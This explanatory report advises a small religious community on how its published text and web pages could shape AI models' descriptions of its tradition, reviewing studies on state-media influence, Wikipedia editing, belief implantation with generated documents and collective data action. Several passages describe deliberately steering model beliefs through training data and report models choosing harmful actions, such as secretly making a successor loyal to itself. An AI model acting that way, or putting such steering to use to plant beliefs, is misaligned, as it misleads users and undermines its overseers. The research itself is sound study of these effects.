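A poor Wikipedia edition can also distort the filters. The *FineWeb2* pipeline lists the most frequent words in a language, partly from its Wikipedia, and keeps a page only if it contains at least two of them. Some editions included so much English that many of the words on the list were English. The developers dealt with this, but otherwise the filter could have kept English pages and thrown out pages written in the language.

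A community that has a Wikipedia edition in its own language should check the existing articles before adding new ones. Deleting a thousand machine-translated articles may do more good than writing fifty new ones. This cleanup requires fluent speakers with time to spare, and a small language may have very few.

### Pages that assistants look up

A page can affect answers through retrieval soon after it goes online, and the community keeps more control over it than over training data. Later searches can pick up corrections, and assistants will eventually stop finding the page if the community takes it down.

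But the page has an effect only when an assistant uses it. The assistant might answer a simple question about the fast from memory. If it searches, it writes a query, receives a list of results, opens a few of them and bases its answer on what it reads. It might choose a travel blog instead of the page, and it may choose different sources for the next user who asks.

A Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025 gives some idea of which sources AI summaries link to. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most common and together supplied 15% of the links in Google's summaries. Government websites supplied 6%. Most links therefore went to other sites, which is encouraging for a small publisher, especially on a subject that few pages cover. Google's AI search has changed a lot since then, and other assistants may link to different sources.

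*terms.txt* reports that people in Pew's study clicked a link in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. So even if Google cites the community's website, most users will read only the summary, which may leave out the community's own terms.

Site owners who block AI training often block retrieval as well, though they don't have to. Lawenda found that in Poland, Hungary and Germany, between a quarter and just over half of the opt-outs from training also covered AI search or assistants. A community that wants to keep its texts out of training but still have assistants quote them needs to block training crawlers by name, and to review the list when companies introduce new ones.

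## Can published text change how a model frames a tradition?

Framing is harder to study than recall because there is no answer key for emphasis or tone. Researchers have studied it mostly in politics, animal welfare and the behaviour of AI systems, not in small religions.

### Articles scripted by a government

China's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, which print them as ordinary articles. *State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Waight, Yang and colleagues, reports six studies of how such articles affect AI models. In the most direct study, the researchers added text to a model's training, and its answers changed.

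They started with Llama 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions of it by continuing its pretraining on different Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news of similar length, on similar topics and from the same years
- random Chinese web pages.

The researchers trained each version on up to 64,000 documents, then gave every version the same post-training in English. They asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the version's answer as more favourable about half the time.

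After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the change therefore came from training on more Chinese text, and the scripted wording added to it.

A win rate shows how often answers changed, not by how much. The answers to one question, "Is China an autocracy?", suggest that the changes could be large:

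| Extra training text (64,000 documents) | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Random web pages | Yes, with the Communist Party in charge |
| Other state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy |

The experiment gave the articles a big advantage. They came at the end of training, when a model has little time to forget them, and they weren't mixed with other text. In a real corpus, 6,400 articles would be scattered among billions of documents. Waight and colleagues say that the experiment demonstrates a plausible mechanism, but that they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

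The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese, and to some extent in English. If the invented community publishes only in its own language, it may mostly change the answers its own members receive, not those outsiders get in English.

### Signs of the same effect in commercial models

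The other five studies looked for evidence that something similar had already happened in models people use. In the first, Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl. About 1.64% of its documents shared long stretches of wording with scripted articles or with an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. State wording was thus concentrated in the subjects where it would matter most for framing. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread through other websites.

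The second study tested whether commercial models had memorised this wording. The researchers gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web.

The next two studies compared answers in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who did not know each answer's original language, judged answers from GPT-3.5. They found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75% of the time for questions about China, compared with 53%, close to chance, for other questions. The pattern also appeared in answers to real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

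Larger models showed a bigger difference between the two languages. An AI judge rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus. These models date from early 2024, and the researchers have since repeated the test on newer ones and posted the results online.

The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. This is only a correlation, and people in those countries may write more favourably about their governments for reasons other than state control. Together with the training experiment, though, it is fairly convincing evidence that state control affects models through their training data.

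Waight and colleagues say their argument applies to any large institution, such as a religious denomination. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a critical mass of content, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that few others use and that is scarce in training data. A community of twenty thousand people is not a large institution, but it might still supply most of the text about itself. If it has its own language, it may also meet the language condition better than any government.

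Consistent phrasing need not conflict with varied wording, since a community can keep its key terms the same and vary the sentences around them.

### Volunteers who edited Wikipedia

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are much closer in size to a small community. These volunteers add sourced information about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, examined 125 of the group's edits to 115 articles and concluded that a small group can shape how AI systems discuss animal welfare. Gnauck belongs to the group, and the other two authors work in or with animal-welfare research organisations.

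The researchers used two methods to estimate which training documents most affected a given output, a task called training-data attribution. Both rely on gradients. A gradient is the set of small parameter changes that would make a model better at predicting a particular piece of text.

The first method, TrackStar, calculates a gradient for each document and for each question, then compares them. A document gets a high score if training on it would move the model's parameters in much the same direction as training on the question. The method doesn't retrain the model or check what it would answer.

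Brazilek and colleagues applied TrackStar to Llama 3.1 8B with 36 pairs of passages. Both passages in a pair came from the same article, one about animal welfare and the other about something like the company's history or finances. For questions about animal welfare, the volunteers' animal welfare passages took 68% of the top five places. For other questions about the same companies and people, they took 52%, which is close to chance.

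The 68% is less impressive than it sounds, because a passage about cage-free eggs should resemble a question about cage-free eggs, whoever wrote it. The 52% is a little odd, because many of the other questions were about things like store numbers and company history. If TrackStar were good at matching subjects, the passages about history and finances should have ranked clearly higher in those comparisons.

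The second method, MAGIC, follows an actual training run. It saves the model's state at every step, then works backwards to estimate how the loss on a question would have changed if a given document had been missing. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters, giving it a short round of further training on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They repeated this five times with the documents in different orders.

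For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents were all the volunteers' edits in every run. For the other questions, four to six of the ten were. MAGIC correctly predicted the order of the losses when the researchers retrained without certain groups of documents, so its estimates seem accurate for this small experiment. But the comparison was easy because the other passages were about unrelated subjects.

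### Predicting text and taking a view

Brazilek and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on the edits alone and another on the random passages alone, then measured each one's perplexity. Perplexity is another way to express the loss:

perplexity = 2^(average loss in bits)

A perplexity of 8 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The results were:

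| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on other Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Training on the edits lowered the average loss on animal-welfare text from about 3.6 bits per token to 3.1. The abstract calls this text "held-out", meaning that the models had not trained on it. But the methods section describes training on each set of passages and then testing on "both text sets", and doesn't mention setting any aside. If the researchers tested the models on the same passages, the improvement comes partly from memorizing those exact sentences.

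Even with new text, lower perplexity would not show that a model's answers to users had changed. The model could get better at predicting sentences about battery cages without its answers becoming more critical of the cages. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not a chatbot's answers. They also note that they had no passages about animal welfare by other writers, so they can't tell whether the volunteers' particular framing had any effect beyond that of the subject itself.

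Nevertheless, they argue that the edits have already influenced the largest commercial models. A document's influence shrinks roughly in proportion to the total amount of training data. A leading model might train on 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 1 trillion for the small model, but they assume that its developer gives Wikipedia three times the normal weight and goes through it three times:

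dilution ≈ 15 trillion / (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

After allowing for other factors, they put the dilution at two to five times.

This calculation has the wrong starting point, because the experiment measured the influence of the 118 passages in a fine-tuning set where they made up half of the documents, not among a trillion tokens. If the passages average 300 tokens, they would make up about one part in 47 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus, even at nine times their normal weight. That is a drop from a half by a factor of more than twenty million. The assumed weight is also generous, since the Olmo 3 pretraining mix included less than one full pass through Wikipedia.

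Brazilek and colleagues also argue that larger models memorize more of their training data, which is true and could offset some of the dilution. They add that news reports and campaigners' websites repeat the information in the edits, so it would appear many times in the training data. But if so, the model would probably have associated a supermarket with its broken promises even without the Wikipedia edit.

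The edits may have influenced commercial models, but nobody has measured this. The invented community might have a better chance of influencing them than the volunteers did, because many other people write about supermarkets. A few accurate paragraphs in the only encyclopedia article about a small religion would make up a much larger share of a model's training text on the subject.

### Assertive and hedged wording

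Brazilek soon criticised the perplexity test herself in *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026). She and Dunn had used it to compare different ways of writing about animals. Passages with moral vocabulary seemed to have a strong effect, but they also contained more of the words common in writing about animal welfare, such as "cruelty". When the researchers wrote new pairs of passages that shared nearly all of these words, the difference in perplexity almost disappeared, which showed that the model had learned vocabulary rather than a point of view.

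Vocabulary does matter to a community that wants models to use its own terms. To measure opinions separately, though, Brazilek and Dunn wrote 50 questions with two possible answers each. One answer favoured animal welfare. The other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion, using almost the same words about animals. They then compared how likely a model found each answer:

preference = average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer − the same average for the other answer

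For training, they wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages on 100 topics. The two passages in a pair described the same situation and differed in one of ten features, such as whether the writer sounded certain. For each feature, they fine-tuned one model on 100 passages that had it and another on 100 that did not, and repeated this five times. The table shows how much higher the preference was with the feature than without it:

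| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certain rather than tentative claims | +0.192 | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe rather than mild harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present rather than distant past | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | No significant effect | No significant effect |
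| Sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging ("may", "possibly") | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Most of the effects were weaker in the larger model, and the strongest nearly disappeared. Certainty, emotion words and evaluative claims no longer had statistically significant effects in that model, but hedging remained harmful in both. The evidence therefore supports removing needless hedges more strongly than it supports adding emphatic claims.

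Both models also chose the pro-welfare answer to 48 of the 50 questions before any of this training. Much of the training on the smaller model weakened that preference. Its score fell from 0.774 to 0.688 after training on claims stated with certainty, but to 0.496 after training on tentative ones. In this case, the assertive text preserved more of an existing preference rather than creating a new one.

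The pro-welfare answers also tended to be slightly more direct, while the others contained more concessions. A model trained on direct statements might prefer direct answers whatever opinion they express. Brazilek and Dunn mention this imbalance and propose correcting it in future work.

The two animal-welfare studies seem to conflict on the effect of concrete detail. In the study of Wikipedia edits, the most influential passages gave specifics, such as a supermarket's commitment to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. Passages with only a rating or a short statement of a politician's position usually ranked lower. In the later study, concrete detail weakened the model's support for animal welfare.

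But "concrete" means different things in the two studies. In the first, it means names, dates and commitments, which help a model predict text about a company's policy. In the second, it means sensory description, such as the feel of cold steel and the sound of claws on metal, which conveys what a scene is like but not what opinion to hold of it. The studies also measured different outcomes, influence on prediction in one and choice of opinion in the other.

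A community's page can combine plain statements with description. It might give the year the founder introduced the fast and describe the smell of the lamp oil. If members regard the fast as a joyful time, the page should say so plainly, because a model may not infer it from the description. If historians disagree about when the founder was born, the page should state that too.

### Text about how AI systems behave

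Training text can also affect how a model acts. AI safety researchers have studied this because the web has many stories about dangerous AI, and a model trained on them might come to act like the machines in them.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They wrote thousands of scenarios in which an AI system must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. For many of these, they generated documents about AI systems in similar situations. The documents, which ranged from news articles to science fiction, made up about 1% of the training text.

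A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training text lowered the rate to 9%. In a separate set of scenarios, for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI systems raised the rate only to 51% in the first set and had no effect in the second.

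The researchers also tried removing text about AI from the corpus. This lowered harmful choices to 31%, a smaller improvement than adding good examples. The result is encouraging for communities because they can publish their own accounts but can't delete what others have written about them.

The amounts of text used are much less encouraging. The added documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, more than 1,800 times the invented community's entire collection. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last 1% of training, 500 million tokens gave most of the benefit, but that is still more than 160 times the collection. But they were trying to change a model's behaviour across thousands of situations, on a subject that the web already discusses at length. Changing how a model describes one little-known religion may take much less text, though no experiment has measured how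 much.

### Does denying a stereotype spread it?

Suppose outsiders often call the community a cult, and it responds on its website, "We are not a cult." A model trained on that sentence learns to expect "cult" after "We are not a", which might also strengthen its association between the community and the word. Whether that makes the model more likely to repeat the accusation depends on how well it learns the negation.

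In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B separately on each of 24 false claims, using 40,000 generated documents that supported the claim and an equal number of web pages. After training on the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model used 450°F in code it wrote for a smart oven. It usually kept to plausible false claims even when another model argued against them. Obviously false claims, such as a new law of gravity, were much less stable.

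Slocum and colleagues also tested documents with warnings that they were false. The model still shifted towards the claims, and the warnings weakened its belief only when the claims were blatantly false. An accusation against an obscure religion isn't blatantly false to a model that knows almost nothing about the religion. A page that repeats the accusation at length and rejects it in one sentence may therefore do harm.

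Models also make mistakes with negation in questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models repeated the original answer in 37–71% of cases when a question became negative. Asked what is not the capital of Spain, for example, a model might still answer "Madrid". The researchers traced these errors to models suppressing the original answer too weakly. The finding is about how models answer questions rather than what they learn from denials, but it is another reason not to rely on the word "not".

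The documents that Tice and colleagues added seem to suggest the opposite. Many described an AI system that considered a harmful action and rejected it, and the models trained on them made fewer harmful choices. But besides denying something, those documents described what the system did instead and often explained why.

None of these experiments tested a stereotype about a group of people. For now, the safest approach is to publish facts that contradict the stereotype. If critics say the community is secretive, its website could explain that anyone may attend the weekly service and that members elect their leaders. If the website has to mention the accusation, it could address it on one page with the evidence instead of denying it on every page.

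### What survives post-training?

Post-training comes after all of this, and it could undo the effect of a community's text. The evidence on this conflicts.

In several experiments, the effects of earlier training lasted through post-training. Llama 2 remained more favourable to China's government after its post-training in English. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, including examples of safe behaviour. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples in its pretraining chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text.

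In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared models' opinions on eight policy issues with the opinions in their training data. The average correlation was 0.88. Olmo 3 was the only model for which they had data from every stage. Its opinions already leaned the same way before post-training, and post-training mostly made them stronger.

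That does not prove that the opinions came from pretraining. The political text in the Olmo 3 post-training data leaned further in the same direction, so it may have reinforced opinions that would otherwise have faded. The pretraining corpora were also so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model's opinions would probably match even a corpus it had never trained on.

Other experiments found that post-training can easily override earlier training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose ships for a fictional trading company. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for the company's dispatchers. They then gave it 8,192 examples of choices in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same decision. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of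 the time.

The researchers then repeated the last step but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit first. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still explain the charter's rules and endorsed them about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but chose profit anyway.

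Something similar could happen with a religion. A model might explain how members understand the fast if a user asks for their view, but use outsiders' terms when the user just asks what the fast is. The published text would have affected the model's knowledge without changing its default framing.

Post-training can weaken the effect of earlier text without directly contradicting it. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 3,000 generated texts about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on a test of concern for animals. Its score fell to 35.7% after further training on general examples of helpful answers. When it was trained on programming tasks instead, it scored 65.2%, not significantly different from the starting score.

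The English version of that test had only 30 questions, and an AI model graded the answers. All the models in the comparison had also trained on the compassion texts, so the results don't show how much of the original score came from those texts. General helpfulness training might also lower an ordinary model's score.

These results are consistent if post-training mostly changes how a model frames the subjects in its examples and similar subjects. The English examples used with Llama 2 probably contained little about China's government, whereas the 164 examples in the shipping experiment dealt with the exact choice the researchers tested. A developer's post-training data is unlikely to include anything about the invented community, so the names and explanations a model learned from the community's pages may survive post-training.

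Judgements about the community are probably less secure. A developer may train a model to mention criticism of new religious movements, or to sound neutral about every faith, and the model could then do the same for a religion that wasn't in the training examples. Consistent with this, Israelsen and colleagues suspected that post-training explained much of the difference between models' advice on conversion.

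The order of the training stages may also matter. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that a model acquired opinions from training on example answers, usually the first step of post-training, and that later training on people's preferences between answers changed those opinions very little. But *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that models that behaved alike after the first step could diverge later, depending on the text used at the end of pretraining. That study measured how often models refused requests, not how they described anything, but it suggests that late pretraining can have effects that don't show up immediately.

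Commercial developers use far more post-training than any of these experiments did. Some also use the earlier stages to shape behaviour. Baines and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that some effects of such text last through later training. The clearest sign that framing from ordinary web text survives in commercial products is still the difference Waight and colleagues found between Chinese and English answers. Claude and GPT-4o described the same government more favourably in one language than in the other, even after their developers' full post-training.

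## What if others write about the same tradition?

A community's own pages are rarely the only text about it. Former members publish memoirs, scholars write articles, and a breakaway congregation may have its own website. A model can train on all of these texts. Researchers don't seem to have measured how rival accounts of one small religion affect a language model, but they have a theory of how a small group can influence a simpler kind of model.

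### How a small group can outweigh everyone else

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied people who coordinate changes to their own data to influence a company's model. Their main example is a classifier, a program that sorts items into fixed categories, that assigns skills to freelancers' résumés. Some freelancers agree to insert an unusual character (the signal) in their résumés and to label those résumés with a skill they chose. They hope the classifier will then assign that skill to any résumé containing the character.

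Suppose a company trains a similar classifier to label texts about groups as "religion", "sect" or "cult". The invented community wants the label "religion" for any text containing its name, so its members contribute texts that have both the name and that label. The theory gives a lower bound on their success, meaning the chance that the classifier chooses their label when the name appears:

success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ − ε / (1 − ε)

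- **α** (alpha) is the share of the training data that the group controls.
- **ξ** (xi) is the share of other people's data that contains the signal, or an upper limit on it.
- **Δ** (delta) is how far the group's label trails the most common label in other people's texts with the signal. If 60% of those texts have the label "cult" and 10% have "religion", Δ is 0.5. Where the gap varies between kinds of text, Δ is the largest gap.
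- **ε** (epsilon) is how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one for its data.

If the community wrote 1,000 of the million texts in a training set, α is 0.001. This example assumes a perfect classifier (ε = 0) and the worst possible disagreement (Δ = 1), in which outsiders all use the same other label.

| | Name almost absent elsewhere | Name common elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| ξ | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
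| Other people's texts with the name | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Lower bound on success | 0.90 | −8.99 |

With these assumptions, the amount subtracted from 1 is the number of outsiders' texts with the name divided by the number of community texts with the name. In the first case, this is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The bound is below 1 because the outsiders' texts could all be of one kind, such as court reports, and outnumber the community's texts of that kind.

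In the second case the bound is below zero, so it doesn't guarantee any success. The community might still succeed, but to be sure of 90% success it would need about 9% of the data, or about 91,000 texts.

It is therefore easier to influence how models describe an obscure subject than a contested one, and a single tradition can contain both. Hardly anyone outside the community writes about how the fast ends, but hundreds of people may have argued about whether the community is a cult. A subject can also be widely discussed without being contested. If most outsiders already use the community's preferred label, Δ is close to zero and their texts do no harm.

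Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training a small language model to classify about 25,000 real résumés. The group succeeded consistently by altering fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5% of the data. When members could change only the text and not the label, they needed to alter 1% to 5% of the résumés, depending on how common the chosen skill already was. Even then, the classifier often listed another skill first.

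When the researchers also gave random labels to some of the other résumés, this weakened the competing evidence, and the group could succeed with fewer members. This suggests that outsiders who contradict one another are less of a problem for a community than outsiders who all repeat the same description.

### From classifiers to language models

The theorem concerns classifiers, not large language models. A classifier has to pick a label, but an assistant can explain that members call their community a religion and some former members call it a cult. The community might consider that answer a success, a failure or simply a fair description.

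Another difficulty is that ε, in the theorem above, measures the classifier's error over the whole dataset. A classifier could ignore a group that supplies 0.1% of the data and still have an ε of only 0.001, yet the formula would give the group a success rate of almost 90%. According to *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), Hardt and colleagues later revised the proof for values of ε above zero by changing the definition. Several later papers measure the error separately for each input, so the classifier has to be nearly right even about rare ones. All the versions agree when ε is zero, so the two cases in the table still hold.

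A language model may not meet that stricter condition, because it can fail to learn a fact that appears less often than the threshold frequency, even when no other text contradicts it. The theory is probably more useful for predicting which account a model favours once it has learned something about the community.

The developer's training method can matter too. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) examined differentially private training, which protects people's privacy by limiting how much any one example can change a model and by adding random noise. In experiments with classifiers, this training also made coordinated groups less effective.

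### When a second group acts

In the original theory, only one group coordinates. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. Each group inserted a character every 20 words and labelled its résumés with a job it had chosen. A group's success rate could drop from nearly 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when the other group acted at the same time.

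The groups clashed when they used the same character for different jobs. They also clashed in one test where they used different characters, because the program that splits text into tokens treated the characters as identical. In that test, one group needed almost twice as many members as the other to succeed. When two groups used different characters for the same job, neither became noticeably less effective.

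The breakaway congregation could cause the first kind of clash if it uses the community's name but describes the religion differently. A slightly different name might not prevent this if a model confuses the two names.

Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, extended the theorem to a second group. With a perfect classifier, their bound amounts to:

success ≥ 1 − D₂ × (second group's texts with the name / first group's texts) − D₀ × (everyone else's texts with the name / first group's texts)

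D₂ and D₀ measure disagreement in the same way as Δ, D₂ for the second group and D₀ for everyone else. The next table applies the formula to the community's 1,000 texts, assuming that about 100 texts by unconnected outsiders also use the name, always with the same unwanted label. All the numbers are invented.

| Second group | Lower bound on success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Scholars with 500 texts, all using the name and the label "religion" | 0.90 |
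| Breakaway congregation with 500 texts, of which 50 use the community's name with another label | 0.85 |
| Former members with 500 texts, all using the name and the label "cult" | 0.40 |
| Missionaries with 1,000 texts, all using the name and the label "cult" | No guarantee |

The scholars' texts don't raise the bound in this formula, though they could help in practice. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar bound for any number of groups. In that bound, a group that wants the same label doesn't add to the penalty for competition.

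The team's later work, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), lets another group's data count for or against a group's own. For each version of the signal, it compares the weight of the group's examples with the support or opposition from everyone else, and allows for the uncertainty of a limited sample. A group can calculate its bound without knowing exactly what the others are doing, though the less it knows, the more cautious the bound. The researchers confirmed that the bounds held for classifiers trained on artificial data and US Census data.

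The framework also covers attempts to break an existing association, which might interest a community that many people call a cult. But this part is also limited to classifiers. The invented community could borrow the general approach by searching for its name and roughly counting the pages by each group of writers, but it shouldn't expect the formula to predict what Claude or GPT will say.

### Is a larger group always better?

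*Sync or Sink* also reports what happens when some members of a group get the instructions wrong. In one experiment, those members inserted the wrong character and gave their résumés random labels. A group that supplied 0.25% of the data with a 10% error rate did better than one that supplied 0.5% with a 40% error rate.

The training set contained 20,000 résumés, so the smaller group had about 45 correct résumés and 5 faulty ones, while the larger group had about 60 correct and 40 faulty. The larger group did worse despite having more correct examples, so the faulty ones must have done harm. When a group's share of the data was held at 0.5%, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% as the error rate rose.

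Wrong labels were the main problem. Groups with at least 0.5% of the data lost much less when members used the wrong character but the right label. By analogy, a volunteer who misspells a community's name might do less damage than one who gets its beliefs wrong.

Accounts can still vary, as long as they agree on the basic facts. When members disagree about one of those facts, such as who counts as the eldest woman, the community has to decide whether to publish a single version. That might make models more consistent, but it would be less accurate because it would hide a disagreement that is part of the tradition.

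### Rivals, critics and scholars

A community and its breakaway congregation may tell the founding story differently but observe the same fast. If both describe the fast in the same way, a model has more text to learn from, without contradictions. The two groups could also agree on a list of undisputed facts while continuing to argue about the founder.

Former members may be few, but they are likely to use the community's name often and to write in a widely spoken language. News sites may then repeat their accounts. The community can't assume that these accounts are false or that its own are more reliable. The theorem's result depends on the number of texts and labels, not on their accuracy, so a larger group that publishes more could influence a model's description more than a small group with a well-founded complaint.

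A different problem arises if scholars call the community by a name its members don't use. Few other texts will then use the members' own name, so the community can easily influence what models say about it under that name, but few outsiders will type that name into an assistant. Under the scholars' name, the community's pages compete with everything the scholars have written. The pages should probably include both names and explain which one members prefer, even if some members dislike seeing the other.

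Missionaries can have the most influence in small languages, where the training text often comes largely from Bible-related sites and Wikipedia. A missionary organisation that publishes a few hundred pages in one of these languages might therefore supply much of what a model learns in that language about local religious practices, while the same number of pages in English would hardly matter.

Which of these writers should count as speaking for the tradition is a separate question, and the mathematics can't answer it.

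### When a government supplies the text

Governments can publish far more than any of these groups, and Waight and colleagues showed that government-scripted news can change a model's answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026) released a dataset that helps show where such influence is most likely. It contains 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages, taken from FineWeb2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb.

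"State media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose content a government controls. The researchers used ratings from the State Media Monitor database, which are based on each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control. The last column below is the product of the other two.

| Language | Pages from all state media | Share of those from state-controlled outlets | Pages from state-controlled outlets |
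|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whose homeland is in north-western China. Of the Uyghur pages, 10.4% come from state-controlled outlets, but these pages may not all represent the Chinese government's view. The ratings also class the US agency that funds Radio Free Asia as state-controlled, and Radio Free Asia has reported extensively in Uyghur on China's treatment of Uyghurs. The state-controlled pages could therefore include opposing government-funded accounts of the same people.

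State media can also help a small language. The Māori and Scottish Gaelic pages come from independent public broadcasters, which may be among the better sources of current writing in those languages.

State media make up only 0.2–0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, but the share of these pages from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, though the 2022 ratings also give a large rise, from 33% to 82%. They attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking crawlers, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed much less.

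The dataset also covers how Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled media describe the Mejlis, a representative body of the Crimean Tatars. The Crimean Tatars are an indigenous minority in Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014. The researchers extracted individual factual statements from these media and grouped them by topic. Russian outlets supplied about 79% of the English statements about the Mejlis, while Ukrainian outlets supplied 68% of those in Russian and Ukrainian. The comparison leaves out other media and anything the Crimean Tatars published themselves, so it doesn't show what a model would learn overall. But a user who asks in English may get an answer based on a different mix of sources than a user who asks in Ukrainian.

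State media can also affect models' answers through retrieval. Li and colleagues gave four older models, including GPT-4o, state-media articles and asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Articles from one country moved the answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when written in English for foreign readers. The articles lowered agreement with Wikipedia in eight of the 16 combinations of model and source, and raised it in two. When the models received articles from all the countries claiming a territory, their answers were more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia.

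A small community can't publish as much as a government, but when few others cover a subject, one clear page may be enough to provide a second account that an assistant can find.

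## How can a community tell whether its data had an effect?

Suppose a community publishes a glossary, and a year later a new model correctly answers a question that the previous one got wrong. The glossary may not be the reason. Newer models are often larger and recall more in general, the new one may have searched the web before answering, and a scholar or journalist may have covered the same subject in the meantime. To find the glossary's effect, the community needs to compare the improvement on facts in the glossary with the improvement on similar facts it has not published.

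### A test that a small group could run

A community could copy the design of an experiment with Wikipedia. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested whether the encyclopedia influences scientific papers or only reflects them. They had specialists write articles on scientific topics that Wikipedia lacked, then published a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. According to Science News' *Wikipedia has become a science reference source*, there were 43 articles on chemistry and 45 on econometrics, and half of each set went online in January 2015. The researchers waited three months, then examined six months of new papers. Wording from the published articles appeared in those papers more often than wording from the unpublished ones. A general trend in science would have affected both halves, so it couldn't explain the difference.

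The community could do much the same with AI models:

1. Choose 40 topics that nobody has described online, and write five questions about each, with the correct answers. Arrange the topics in similar pairs, such as two minor festivals.
2. Put all 200 questions to current models with retrieval off.
3. Write a page on every topic, then flip a coin for each pair to decide which of the two pages goes online. Finishing all the pages first stops volunteers from taking more care over the published ones.
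4. Keep the other pages offline, and don't mention their contents in the published ones.
5. When models with newer training data come out, ask the same questions again and compare the change in the two halves.

A chat app may search the web without making this obvious, so it's safer to use a developer's programming interface with search turned off, or a downloaded model on a computer with no internet connection.

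The test questions have to stay offline too, because a model that has trained on them and their answers could score well without having learned anything from the community's pages. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searched web crawls for well-known AI tests and found up to 40% of the entries in one reading test.

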